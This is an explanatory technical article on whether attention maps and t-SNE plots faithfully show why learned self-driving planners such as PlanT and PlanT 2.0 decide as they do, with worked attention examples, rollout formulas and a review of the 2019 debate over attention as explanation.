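# Attention maps and t-SNE plots as evidence about how driving planners decide

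## How learned driving planners work and what the two kinds of picture display

A learned driving planner is a neural network, or part of one, that computes the path and speed a self-driving vehicle should follow over the next few seconds. Engineers train it on examples of driving instead of writing its driving rules by hand. Some planners are one module in a chain, behind a perception module that detects and locates other road users. Others are part of an end-to-end system, a single network that runs from the sensors to the driving decision. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reports that engineers can trace a fault in a chain of modules to its origin, but that errors add up along the chain. It also reports that an end-to-end network tunes every stage towards the driving task, but is much harder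 to explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies such as Wayve are deploying end-to-end models on public streets.

Nobody can tell why a planner made a decision by reading its millions of parameters, so papers on planners often include pictures of its internals. An attention map shows how strongly the network draws on each object or image region in one traffic scene. A t-SNE plot shows many scenes as dots on a plane, where scenes that the network represents similarly tend to lie close together. Papers present attention maps as evidence that the planner attends to the right road user, and t-SNE plots as evidence that it separates intents, which are the manoeuvres under way, such as turning left, going straight or yielding.

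### Inputs, outputs and training

The ego vehicle is the one the planner drives, and agents are the other road users. In the simplest case, the planner's input is a list of agents. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner for the driving simulator CARLA that receives six numbers for every vehicle within 30 metres: its speed, two coordinates relative to the ego vehicle, heading, width and length. The planner receives the route in the same format, as two lane-wide boxes along the road ahead. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) extends the list to pedestrians, static obstacles, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights, and adds a coarse map of the road layout.

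Other planners start from camera images. The planner that Gagvani and colleagues trained uses a single front camera, and *VLG-Drive* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses three cameras. Images do not show where the passenger wants to go, so a camera-based planner also needs a route command, typically left, right or straight.

Planners differ in whether they take the ego vehicle's own speed as an input. The design in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) adds an encoding of the current speed to that of the command. Gerstenecker and colleagues left the speed out of PlanT 2.0 because performance dropped in preliminary trials that included it. They attribute the drop to causal confusion, in which a network relies on an input that accompanies the right action without being the reason for it. Gagvani and colleagues similarly worried that a network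 could learn to bypass the image, because past motion alone scores well on some benchmarks.

The planners' output is geometric. Waypoints are future positions at fixed time intervals, so their spacing implies a speed. For example, two waypoints 0.25 seconds and 2.5 metres apart mean a speed of 10 metres per second. A path is a row of points at fixed distances, so it specifies where to steer but not how fast to drive. The original PlanT produces four waypoints. PlanT 2.0 produces eight, covering two seconds, and 20 path points one metre apart. The planner of Gagvani and colleagues instead generates a set of candidate trajectories, assigns each a cost and selects the one with the lowest cost.

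Most of this training is imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the network's parameters until its output for each situation in a collection of driving examples is close to what the demonstrating driver did. For PlanT, the main training error is the absolute difference between planned and demonstrated waypoint coordinates, summed over both coordinates and averaged over the four waypoints. Both versions of PlanT copy a scripted expert rather than a human driver. This expert is a rule-based program that reads the true positions of all vehicles from the simulator, and PlanT 2.0 learned from about 500,000 samples of its driving. Zhang and colleagues and Gagvani and colleagues trained on recorded driving instead, the latter on 250,000 samples. In either case the main error compares the planned path with the demonstrated one, so a planner that brakes at the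 right moment scores well whatever in the scene caused it to brake.

### Tokens, attention and embeddings

The planners above are all built around the transformer, a network that processes a set of vectors called tokens. An object-level planner such as PlanT has one token per agent, while a camera-based planner has one per image patch. VLG-Drive divides each of its three camera images into a 17-by-30 grid, which gives 1,530 image tokens, and adds a few dozen tokens for general context.

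Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. In each layer of the network, a token receives a weighted average of vectors computed from the other tokens and usually from itself. The attention weights used in this average are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Each layer computes several such averages in parallel, in units called attention heads. Some tokens represent nothing in the scene and only collect information needed for the output. PlanT has one such token, PlanT 2.0 has one for each waypoint and path point, and VLG-Drive has eight, one for each half-second of the next four seconds.

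An embedding is the vector a network uses internally to represent an agent, a patch, a trajectory or the whole scene. In PlanT 2.0, each token's embedding has 512 numbers. The individual numbers do not necessarily mean anything to a person, so authors use plots.

An object-level planner uses one token per agent, so each attention weight belongs to a particular car or other agent. A camera-based planner's weights are harder to interpret because they belong to image patches. A nearby car covers many patches, and a distant one may share its only patch with the road behind it.

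### One junction scene in both pictures

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a junction with the route command "straight". A car directly ahead is leaving the junction, and another is coming from the side and will cross the ego vehicle's path. A sensible driver watches the crossing car and hardly needs to watch the one that is leaving. This scene is based on an example that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) found when they ran PlanT 2.0 in simulation for *Attention Is Not Relevance*.

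For an object-level planner, the attention map of this scene would be an overhead sketch with each car shaded by its score. If the junction has no signs or lights, PlanT 2.0 handles 33 tokens here: the two cars, the road map, the speed limit, the route and 28 output points. It has eight layers of eight heads, and each head has its own 33 by 33 table of weights, so whoever draws the map must reduce almost 70,000 weights to one score per car. Renz and colleagues scored each vehicle by summing the output token's attention weights on it over all layers and heads. In their example, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also summed the weights, and the leaving car scored highest while the crossing car fell below the cutoff.

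For a camera-based planner, the attention map would be a colour overlay on the camera images. *MOJITO* (2026) averages the attention weights over eight future waypoints and overlays the result on the image patches, with one map for each of several transformer blocks. In the junction scene, the overlay might well be brightest around the leaving car, but that car is on the stretch of road that the ego vehicle will use next. Zhang and colleagues found that the cells along the vehicle's path made up 2.19% of their image grid and received 12.89% of the attention on it. A bright patch around the leaving car could therefore be attention to the road. Their weights also shifted with the driving command. In scenes with a left command, the front-left camera received 36.9% of the attention and the front-right camera 23.6%. With a right command, the shares were 15.1% and 32.8%.

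In a t-SNE plot, the same junction would be one dot. The author runs the planner on thousands of scenes, takes one embedding from each, and uses t-SNE to arrange them on a plane so that nearby embeddings tend to stay close together. The plot shows neither car. The author also chooses what the colours mean. If they mark the route command, the junction's dot gets the colour for "straight" and probably lies among other straight-on scenes. But the ego vehicle is also yielding, and if the author coloured the same dots by whether the vehicle yields, the two colours might be neatly separated or thoroughly mixed.

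The dots in published plots stand for different things. In *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), each dot is a camera image from a small robot's surroundings, and the paper matches the clusters to turn and forward commands. *LAP* (2025) uses UMAP, a relative of t-SNE, to plot encoded trajectories. These had no intent labels, so *LAP* sorted them into ten groups with an automatic clustering method and called the groups intent categories. *PrismAD* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a t-SNE plot with three groups, each from a different branch of the network. The group named "intent" comes from the branch that handles the route command and the ego vehicle's state, and the other two come from the branches for agents and for road geometry. The plot does not separate left turns from right turns.

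### Four claims about an agent

If the map of the junction had highlighted the crossing car, a reader could take it to support any of four claims:

1. Information from the crossing car is mixed into the vectors from which the planner computes its output.
2. The crossing car changes the plan: without it, and with all else the same, the planned path or speed would be different.
3. The crossing car is the agent that ought to change the plan.
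4. The planner follows the rule that a person would read into the picture, namely to give way to a car that is about to cross.

Only the claim about mixing is about attention weights. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez distinguish an attention weight, which describes how strongly information from an object flows into an output token within one head of one layer, from the object's causal effect on the output. Later layers can cancel or fail to use what an earlier layer mixed in. Establishing the effect on the plan, called influence, requires an intervention. The simplest is to delete the car from the input and run the planner again.

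Measurements on the planner can't show whether the car ought to matter, because that requires an outside standard. Several are in use. Some definitions listed by Lusvarghi and Gozalvez count an object as relevant if failing to detect it could endanger the ego vehicle, and others if it would make a human driver stop or change lane. A planner can be influenced more by irrelevant agents than by relevant ones. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports an experiment on the planner SparseDrive that removed agents one at a time and recorded how much the plan moved. The 150 agents that the audit had flagged as spurious, which lay off the drivable corridor, had a mean influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for the 64 agents that were genuinely relevant to the plan. This doesn't show that spurious agents generally have more influence, since the flagged agents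 were a small selection and the mean for another 3,151 agents in the spurious background was only about 0.005.

The claim about the rule is the most ambitious because it concerns scenes that are not in the picture. Gerstenecker and colleagues placed a construction site in the ego vehicle's lane, and PlanT 2.0 steered around it. The planner did the same when they moved the site to the opposite lane, where it blocked nothing. Although the site rightly influenced the plan in the original scene, the planner was not following the rule "go round what is in the way".

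### Three claims about an intent

Claims about intents can also be ranked from weakest to strongest. The weakest claim is that the plot shows groups that match the intents. A stronger claim is that the intent can be read from the embeddings themselves. Researchers can test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover the intent from the embedding vector. The strongest claim is that the planner uses the intent, so that changing this information inside the network or at its input changes the plan accordingly.

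Intent is easy to read from a planner's internal state when it is an input. Gagvani and colleagues feed the route intent directly into the token from which their planner computes its trajectories, so some trace of it probably remains there. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) found that, in a driving model built on a vision-language model, the navigation command was readable long before the token's hidden state was in a form the planner could use. In merging and traffic-sign scenarios, a linear probe recovered the command from the first hidden state with 95 to 98% accuracy. When given the hidden states of successive layers, however, the unchanged planning component produced good trajectories only from the late layers.

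A planner can also carry information through to its last block with almost no effect on its plan. *LaWanle* (2026) finds that switching the command from left to right at a T-junction turns the end of the plan by less than one degree in a planner called WA-JEPA, compared with about 80 degrees in two others, UniAD and AutoVLA. After WA-JEPA's last block, switching the command changes the network's internal state as much as driving one metre per second faster does, yet the speed change turns the plan more, by 2.5 degrees. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which the planner never needed the command because the images already showed which way the car would turn. With the command set to "straight", the plan still followed the recorded turn in 279 of 300 test cases.

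### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it matches what people expect. Renz and colleagues write that PlanT attends to objects that "match our intuition" about relevance for safe driving, which is a claim about plausibility. The explanation may also be faithful, but agreement with intuition does not establish that. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) points out that harmless-looking scenes can still lead to unsafe decisions, so intuition about a scene is not a safe guide to the planner either.

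Attention maps seem faithful because they consist of numbers from the model's own computation. For this reason, Atakishiyev and colleagues class built-in attention as an intrinsic explanation, as opposed to one constructed after the fact. The model does use these weights, but the car with the largest weight is not necessarily the reason for the braking.

At the junction, a map can have either property without the other. A map that highlights the crossing car is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the planner slows down for the leaving car. In that case, a map that highlights the leaving car is implausible but faithful, and it is useful to an engineer because it exposes a fault. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found a map that was neither plausible nor faithful. The summed attention highlighted the leaving car, but when they deleted the cars one at a time, it was deleting the crossing car that changed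 the plan. Anyone who trusted the map would have reported that the planner overlooked the crossing car, and would have looked for a fault that the planner did not have.

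## What an attention weight measures

In the junction scene, the car with the most attention was not the car that changed the plan. This can happen even in a very small network. An attention weight is a number that an attention head multiplies by a vector computed from a token, and the size of the product depends as much on the vector as on the weight.

### One planning token in one head

Wan, Li and Kusari (2024), in *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, trained a network for a simulated three-lane highway. The network has only one attention layer, which makes it easy to follow. Its input is a table with one row for the ego vehicle and one for each of six neighbouring vehicles. Each row has five numbers: whether the vehicle is present, its two coordinates and its two velocity components. The network first converts each row into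 an embedding.

An attention head then multiplies the embeddings by learned matrices. The ego vehicle's embedding yields a query, and each of the seven embeddings yields a key and a value. The query and the keys only determine the weights, while the values are what the head passes on. To score a vehicle, the head takes the dot product of the query and that vehicle's key, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It then divides the score by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. With *q* for the query, and *k*, *v* and *α* for the key, value and weight of token *j*:

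$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, calls this scaled dot-product attention. The paper added the division because unscaled dot products performed worse than an older scoring method when the keys were long.

In Wan and colleagues' network, only the ego vehicle has a query, so each head produces a single row of seven weights per scene. In PlanT 2.0, every token has a query, so each head produces a full table with one row per token. An attention map of the plan uses only the output tokens' rows.

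Because of the softmax, each weight is relative to the other tokens in the scene. If a new vehicle with a high score appears, every other weight falls, even though nothing about the existing vehicles has changed.

### Two cars and a route

Suppose a planning token attends to car A, car B and the route, with scores of 1.61, 0.69 and 1.10. The exponentials of these scores are about 5, 2 and 3, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. To keep the example simple, let each value be a single number, the change in planned speed in metres per second. Car A and the route have a value of 0, and car B has a value of -10. The head's output is 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (-10) + 0.3 × 0 = -2, so the vehicle slows by 2 metres per second.

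There are two ways to test whether car A matters. One is to blank its value, setting it to zero and leaving the weights alone. The value is already zero, so nothing changes. The other is to delete car A's token before the softmax. The exponentials 2 and 3 remain, so the weights become 0.4 for car B and 0.6 for the route, and the output becomes -4. This changes the plan by 2 metres per second, the same amount as deleting car B, which brings the output to 0.

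| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) | Output after deletion | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | -4 | 2 |
| Car B | 0.2 | -10 | -2 | 0 | 2 |
| Route | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | -2.9 | 0.9 |

Car A has the highest attention weight and car B the lowest, but only car B makes any contribution. Deleting either car has an effect of the same size, and deleting the route has a smaller effect.

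The deletion effect has a simple formula. If the head's output is *y*, deleting token *j* changes it by

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(y - v_j)$$

The effect of deleting a token depends on how far its value is from the output, whether or not that value is zero. Car A has half of the weight, so deleting it gives car B a larger share and changes the output. A car whose value equalled the output, -2, would contribute to the braking, but deleting it would change nothing, however large its weight.

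Both tests are valid, but they suit different questions. Contribution is the right measure of where the braking came from, and it points to car B. Deletion is the right test of whether the vehicle would have driven differently without car A, and it shows that the vehicle would have. The direction of the change also matters. The vehicle brakes harder without car A and doesn't brake at all without car B, but a score that records only the size of the change doesn't distinguish more braking from less.

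### Value norms

In a real planner, a value is a vector. In PlanT 2.0, it has 64 numbers if each layer splits the embedding evenly among its heads. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length, or norm, of the vector each token adds. Because a head also multiplies its result by an output matrix, they included that step. If *f*(*x*) is the value of token *x* multiplied by the output matrix, the token's score is the norm of *α f*(*x*) instead of the attention weight *α* alone. For several heads, they added the vectors before taking the norm, so that opposite contributions cancel.

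They applied this to BERT, a transformer that processes text, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found very large weights on the separator, a token that marks where a text segment ends. The norm of *f*(*x*) tended to be small where these weights were large, so the separator contributed little despite the attention it received. Across almost 35 million weights on separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the norm was -0.69, where -1 would mean that a larger weight always came with a smaller norm. For ordinary words, the correlation was only -0.06.

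Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model. They matched each English word to the German word with the highest score and compared the pairs with a reference. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with norms. This modest improvement shows that norms match the expected word pairs better, which is closer to evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

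For the two cars, the norm and the contribution both rank car B above car A. But the norm measures only how much a token adds to the vector, and the later layers determine how much of that reaches the plan. Suppose each value had a second number that the planner ignores when it computes speed, and car A's value was (0, 30). Car A's weighted vector would have a norm of 15, compared with 2 for car B, so car A would rank first even though it adds nothing to the speed.

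### Tokens that collect attention without content

An attention head's softmax weights always add up to 1, so the head has to put weight somewhere even if no token has anything useful for it. Researchers call a token that receives such weight an attention sink. The separator token in BERT fits this description, since Kobayashi and colleagues interpret attention to it as a "no-op", an operation that collects nothing.

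In vision transformers, patches of empty background can attract attention in a similar way. Some designs add register tokens, which are learned tokens that represent no part of the image and can take over this role. Without them, a bright patch on an attention map may reveal little about the image. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a method for explaining predictions by manipulating attention, reports a related problem with rollout, a way of combining attention across layers. On a model that generates text from images, the rollout maps had large artefacts at the last two image patches. The paper tentatively attributes these to the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to earlier ones. Those two patches may have been more than sinks, since they could also gather information from the patches before them.

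Car A in the example is a sink because it takes half of the weight and contributes nothing, yet deleting it doubled the braking. A sink can therefore affect the output by reducing the weight left for other tokens. Leaving a sink out of a map can also distort the map. If a sink takes 0.9 of the weight and two cars receive 0.06 and 0.04, a map of only the cars may make one stand out clearly, although both received little weight.

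### Residual paths and mixed tokens

In a planner with several layers, each layer adds the output of attention to the vector a token already had, rather than replacing that vector. The shortcut that carries the old vector forward is called the residual connection. If the planning token in the example entered the layer with a planned speed of 10 metres per second, it would leave with 8. The weights are used only to calculate the -2. If car B's value were -0.1 instead of -10, the head would subtract only 0.02, but the attention map would look the same.

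The second complication is that attention mixes information between tokens. Car A's token enters the first layer with information only about car A. If it attends strongly to car B in that layer, it also carries information about car B from the second layer onwards. The planning token can then get information about car B by attending to car A, which the map shows as attention to car A. Something similar may have happened with the leaving car at the junction, but a deletion test can't show whether it did.

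### Last layer, sum and rollout

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared three ways of reducing PlanT 2.0's attention tables to one score per car. Let *A*^(*l*, *h*) be the table for head *h* in layer *l*, where *H* is the number of heads and *L* is the number of layers. The relevant entry in each table is the one for output token *y* and object *o*.

The last-layer score averages over the heads of the final layer and ignores all earlier ones:

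$$\text{Last}_{y,o} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} A^{(L,h)}_{y,o}$$

The sum over all heads and layers is the score that Renz and colleagues used for the original PlanT:

$$\text{Sum}_{y,o} = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} A^{(l,h)}_{y,o}$$

Rollout, which comes from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to account for both residual connections and mixing. It averages each layer's heads into one table, here written with a bar, and combines that table with the identity matrix *I*, in which every token attends only to itself. It then multiplies the results across layers:

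$$\text{Rollout} = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)}\tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses this version. *GMAR* (2025) leaves out the factors of one half, which makes every score 256 times as large over eight layers but doesn't change the ranking.

The scores can disagree even in a small model with two layers, one head per layer, and tokens for the plan, car A and car B. In the first layer, the planning token puts a weight of 0.2 on itself, 0.2 on car A and 0.6 on car B. Car A puts 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on car B, and car B attends only to itself. In the second layer, the planning token puts 0.8 on car A and 0.2 on car B.

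| Score | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Rollout | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Rollout ranks car B first because it adds up every route by which car B's information could reach the planning token. The direct route in the second layer contributes 0.10, the route through car A's token contributes 0.16, and the information about car B that the planning token carried over from the first layer contributes 0.15. The planning token's own share of the rollout is 0.30.

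The three scores also favour different patterns of attention. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez explain that a sum can be high when an object gets strong attention in just a few heads or layers. The sum can therefore identify an agent that affects the planner through only one part of the network, but stray peaks in attention can also raise the scores of irrelevant agents. Rollout multiplies attention across layers, so it tends to favour objects that get attention consistently. On Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's planner, the last-layer score was the least accurate of the three.

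An object's score also depends on which output tokens are included. Each object's overall score was the sum of its scores for 22 output tokens: the two waypoints that set the planned speed and all 20 path points. A car that makes the vehicle brake but not change its path might therefore score highly for only two of the 22 tokens.

Rollout relies on a fixed guess that half of each token's content passes through the residual connection in every layer, although it looks more principled than the other two. In the example with the speed of 10, the true share was much larger. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore states that it uses words such as "influence" for the propagation that rollout encodes, not for how the transformer's internal states actually develop. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* also proposes attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe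 capacities and computes the largest possible flow from an input to an output. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by about four for rollout and about 16 for attention flow, a serious disadvantage for camera-based planners with more than a thousand tokens.

Rollout is also computed without using the model's output. An image classifier's rollout map is therefore the same whichever class one wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* notes. *AtMan* compared rollout with its own method, which takes the output into account. On an image dataset, rollout had a precision score of 43.6 and *AtMan*'s method 65.5. On a text dataset, the scores were 23.1 and 73.7. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rollout because *AtMan* had to adapt it to a type of model that rollout was not designed for.

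None of the three scores uses the value vectors. In the single-head example with two cars and a route, all three scores rank car A first and car B last, although car B is the only reason for the braking.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing argued over these problems in 2019, before attention maps of transformer planners became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) assumed that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Most of their tests used a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information forward.

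Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agree with two other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient, which is how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the word's input. The other is how much the output changes when the word is removed. They ranked the words of each text by all three measures and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average tau of about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with removal. On a question-answering task that required two supporting facts, both were close to zero. Gradients and removal agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

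Mixing between words seems to be a large part of the reason. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.67. A planner with eight layers mixes its tokens repeatedly, so the weaker agreement found with the recurrent network is probably more relevant. Still, Jain and Wallace did not consider gradients or removal the ground truth. The two-car example shows why, since weight, contribution and deletion give three rankings there, each correct for what it measures.

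"Attention is not Explanation" reports that shuffling the attention weights of trained networks, with everything else unchanged, often barely moved the prediction, even when one word had held most of the attention. It also describes a search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave practically the same prediction. Among the exceptions was a network that recognised diabetes from patients' discharge summaries. Changing its weights did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words were decisive.

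Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first set of experiments but objected to the second. One objection was that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them. In the two-car example, swapping the weights of car A and the route gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and leaves the output at -2. But the head would never compute those weights in this scene, because the query and the keys determine them.

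Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a prediction can have more than one explanation. A film review in the dataset has 179 words on average, and the network combines all their weights into a single number, so it is unsurprising that other weights can produce the same number. The swap is equally uninformative about car B, which causes the braking both before and after it. They note that the question-answering task with the most open-ended answers was harder to manipulate. A planner outputs a series of points, which should also make alternative weights harder to find, but a camera-based planner with over a thousand image tokens has many more weights to vary.

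To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained entire networks to copy the original predictions using different attention weights. They succeeded, but on most datasets the weights could not differ as much as in the earlier search without changing the predictions. On film reviews, such a network was as accurate as the original. They concluded that this should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model, a position closer to the earlier paper's than the two titles suggest.

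"Attention is not not Explanation" also tests whether the original network's attention weights are useful to another model. It gives fixed weights to a simple model that looks at each word by itself, then measures the model's F1 score, where 1 is perfect. On the diabetes task, the model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the original weights, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to copy the original's predictions while using different attention. On film reviews, the scores were 0.863, 0.905 and 0.700. The original weights clearly pick out informative words, but that doesn't prove the original network relied on those words. For a planner, the equivalent result would show that attention picks out cars a good driver should watch, but not that those cars change the plan.

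"Attention is not not Explanation" describes a check that would be easy to repeat on a planner, in which a network is retrained with all its attention weights forced to be equal. On one set of news articles, the network's score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. When the drop is this small, the learned weights are hardly needed, and there is little point in using them as an explanation.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the more modest premise that a larger weight marks a more important input to the attention layer itself. They set a weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1, which is the same operation as deleting car A. Removing the input with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90% of the documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed their main models' decisions.

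Serrano and Smith then removed inputs one after another, from the highest-ranked down, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change it after few removals. For every model that mixed words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention weight at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models that did not mix words, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Of the three papers' conclusions, this one has the best support because it does not depend on the weights being either a unique explanation or arbitrary.

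Work since then has mostly tried to improve attention-based explanations or define their limits. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) draws the same distinction between faithful and plausible explanations, so human approval can't settle the dispute. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed repairs, including value norms, and cites researchers who ask why attention should be repaired when other methods are already designed to measure importance. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a review which argues that the answer depends heavily on the task, so each field has to test its own models. The 2019 experiments don't settle the question for planners because they mainly tested text classifiers with one attention layer, and Serrano and Smith warned that models with several heads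 might behave differently.

Wan and colleagues mention both sides of the dispute in one sentence and then interpret high weights as importance. In their driving network, the weight on the leading vehicle rose as it came closer, and when the ego vehicle moved one lane to the left, the weight on the leading vehicle in that lane rose too. Both patterns are plausible. They then used a method that infers a graph of causal links from statistical dependencies, and concluded that the vehicles in the target lane influence the lane change. But they ran this analysis on the attention weights from the ten seconds before each lane change. The graph can show which weights vary together, but it doesn't establish that any vehicle changed the steering, because nobody removed or moved a vehicle while holding the rest of the scene fixed.

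## Whether attention picks out the agent that changes the plan

Tests of attention in PlanT and PlanT 2.0 are more direct than Wan and colleagues' analysis, but their results seem to conflict. In one test, a scripted driver given only the vehicle with the most attention drove almost as well as one given every vehicle. In another, PlanT's attention agreed with human judgement no better than a simple ranking by distance did. In a third, at most about half of the vehicles that PlanT 2.0's attention singled out measurably affected the plan. The results differ so much partly because each test defines the right agent differently.

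### Three definitions of the right agent

The right agent can be defined as the one a scripted expert has to know about to drive safely, or as the one people call important. It can also be defined as the one whose removal changes the output of the planner under study, and only this definition is based on the agent's influence on that planner.

A car that gives way can be relevant under one definition and irrelevant under another. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a simulation in which a car stops before a T-junction to let the ego vehicle pass. The ego vehicle, running the open-source driving system Autoware, planned exactly the same trajectory with the car as without it, so the car had no influence on the plan. Yet the paper reports that a human-annotated dataset labels the car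 as relevant under the same conditions. That label is reasonable, since the car could still pull out. An attention map that highlighted the car would be plausible but unfaithful.

### The driving-score test of PlanT

The claim that attention finds the right agent goes back to the original PlanT. Renz and colleagues tested it with a measure they call the Relative Filtered Driving Score, which works as follows:

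1. They run the planner on the current scene without carrying out its plan, and give each vehicle a relevance score. For PlanT, this is the vehicle's summed attention.
2. They hide every vehicle except the highest-scoring one from the scripted expert.
3. The expert drives with this restricted view, and the planner selects the visible vehicle afresh at each time step.
4. They divide the expert's driving score by the score it achieves when it checks for collisions with all vehicles. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions such as collisions.

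A result of 100 means that the expert drove as well with one visible vehicle as with all of them. The result was 96.82 when PlanT's attention selected the vehicle and 29.13 when the expert received only the nearest one. The third selector was PlanCNN, a convolutional network trained on the same data and input information as PlanT. PlanCNN has no attention weights, so the team removed one vehicle at a time from its input image and ranked the vehicles by how far the planned waypoints moved. With this ranking, the result was 82.83.

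The test suits this expert, which brakes for one vehicle at a time. It also shows that PlanT's attention doesn't merely follow distance. In one pictured scene, two nearby cars are pulling away fast, and the highest attention falls on a more distant car that the ego vehicle would hit if it didn't brake.

But PlanT's waypoints do not affect the score, because the expert does the driving. A planner whose attention always peaked on the vehicle it was about to hit, but whose value vectors for all vehicles were zero, like car A's in the earlier example, would drive straight into that vehicle. It could still score 100. The score shows that PlanT's attention contains information the expert can use, but not whether PlanT uses it.

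False alarms also have little effect on the score. If the road is clear and attention peaks on a parked car, the expert receives the parked car, finds no collision ahead and drives on. Highlighting the wrong vehicle lowers the score only when another vehicle is a hazard. A planner could therefore score well even if most of the vehicles it highlighted were irrelevant.

The gap between 96.82 and 82.83 also does not show that attention is a better guide than removal, because the comparison changes both the planner and the relevance method. It lacks a test that removes vehicles one at a time from PlanT's input. A score near 97 on that test would suggest that PlanT responds to more suitable vehicles than PlanCNN does, and a score near 83 would favour attention as a selector. PlanCNN's lower score might even reflect a faithful measurement. If PlanCNN reacts to the wrong vehicles, removal identifies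 those vehicles correctly, and the expert drives badly as a result. This comparison is therefore not enough to support Renz and colleagues' conclusion that PlanT is "more explainable" than convolutional planners.

They also report that PlanT sometimes gave the highest attention to a car close behind the ego vehicle and missed the one that mattered.

### Agreement with human annotators

The same attention scores did less well when compared with people's judgements. In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) collected 409 simulated driving videos, each 13 seconds long and seen from above. They hired 188 annotators with US driving licences and asked them to imagine taking control at the end of a video, then draw boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch to drive safely. At least five people annotated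 each video. An object counted as important if three or more people marked it and as unimportant if at most one did. The researchers excluded objects marked by two people from the evaluation.

Gupta and colleagues compared rankings by average precision, which is 1 when all important objects rank above all unimportant ones. Ranking by PlanT's attention scored 0.572, and ranking by distance scored 0.630. On the best F1 score over all cutoffs, the two were almost level, at 0.594 for attention and 0.599 for distance. For vehicles alone, attention was marginally ahead on F1, with 0.598 against 0.593, but still behind on average precision. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite this study as evidence that attention can be an accurate proxy for relevance, which is a generous reading because attention did not clearly outperform distance.

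The same kinds of ranking come out in a different order under the two tests:

| Ranking | Expert's relative driving score | Average precision against annotators |
|---|---|---|
| By distance, nearest first | 29.13 | 0.630 |
| By PlanT's attention | 96.82 | 0.572 |
| By effect of removal | 82.83 (PlanCNN) | 0.466 (LAV) |

Distance moves from last place to first because the annotators marked everything a careful driver would watch, while the expert needs only the one vehicle it might hit. On straight roads, the annotators generally marked the cars just ahead and just behind. Attention to a car just behind the ego vehicle could therefore count as a success here, although Renz and colleagues count it as a failure.

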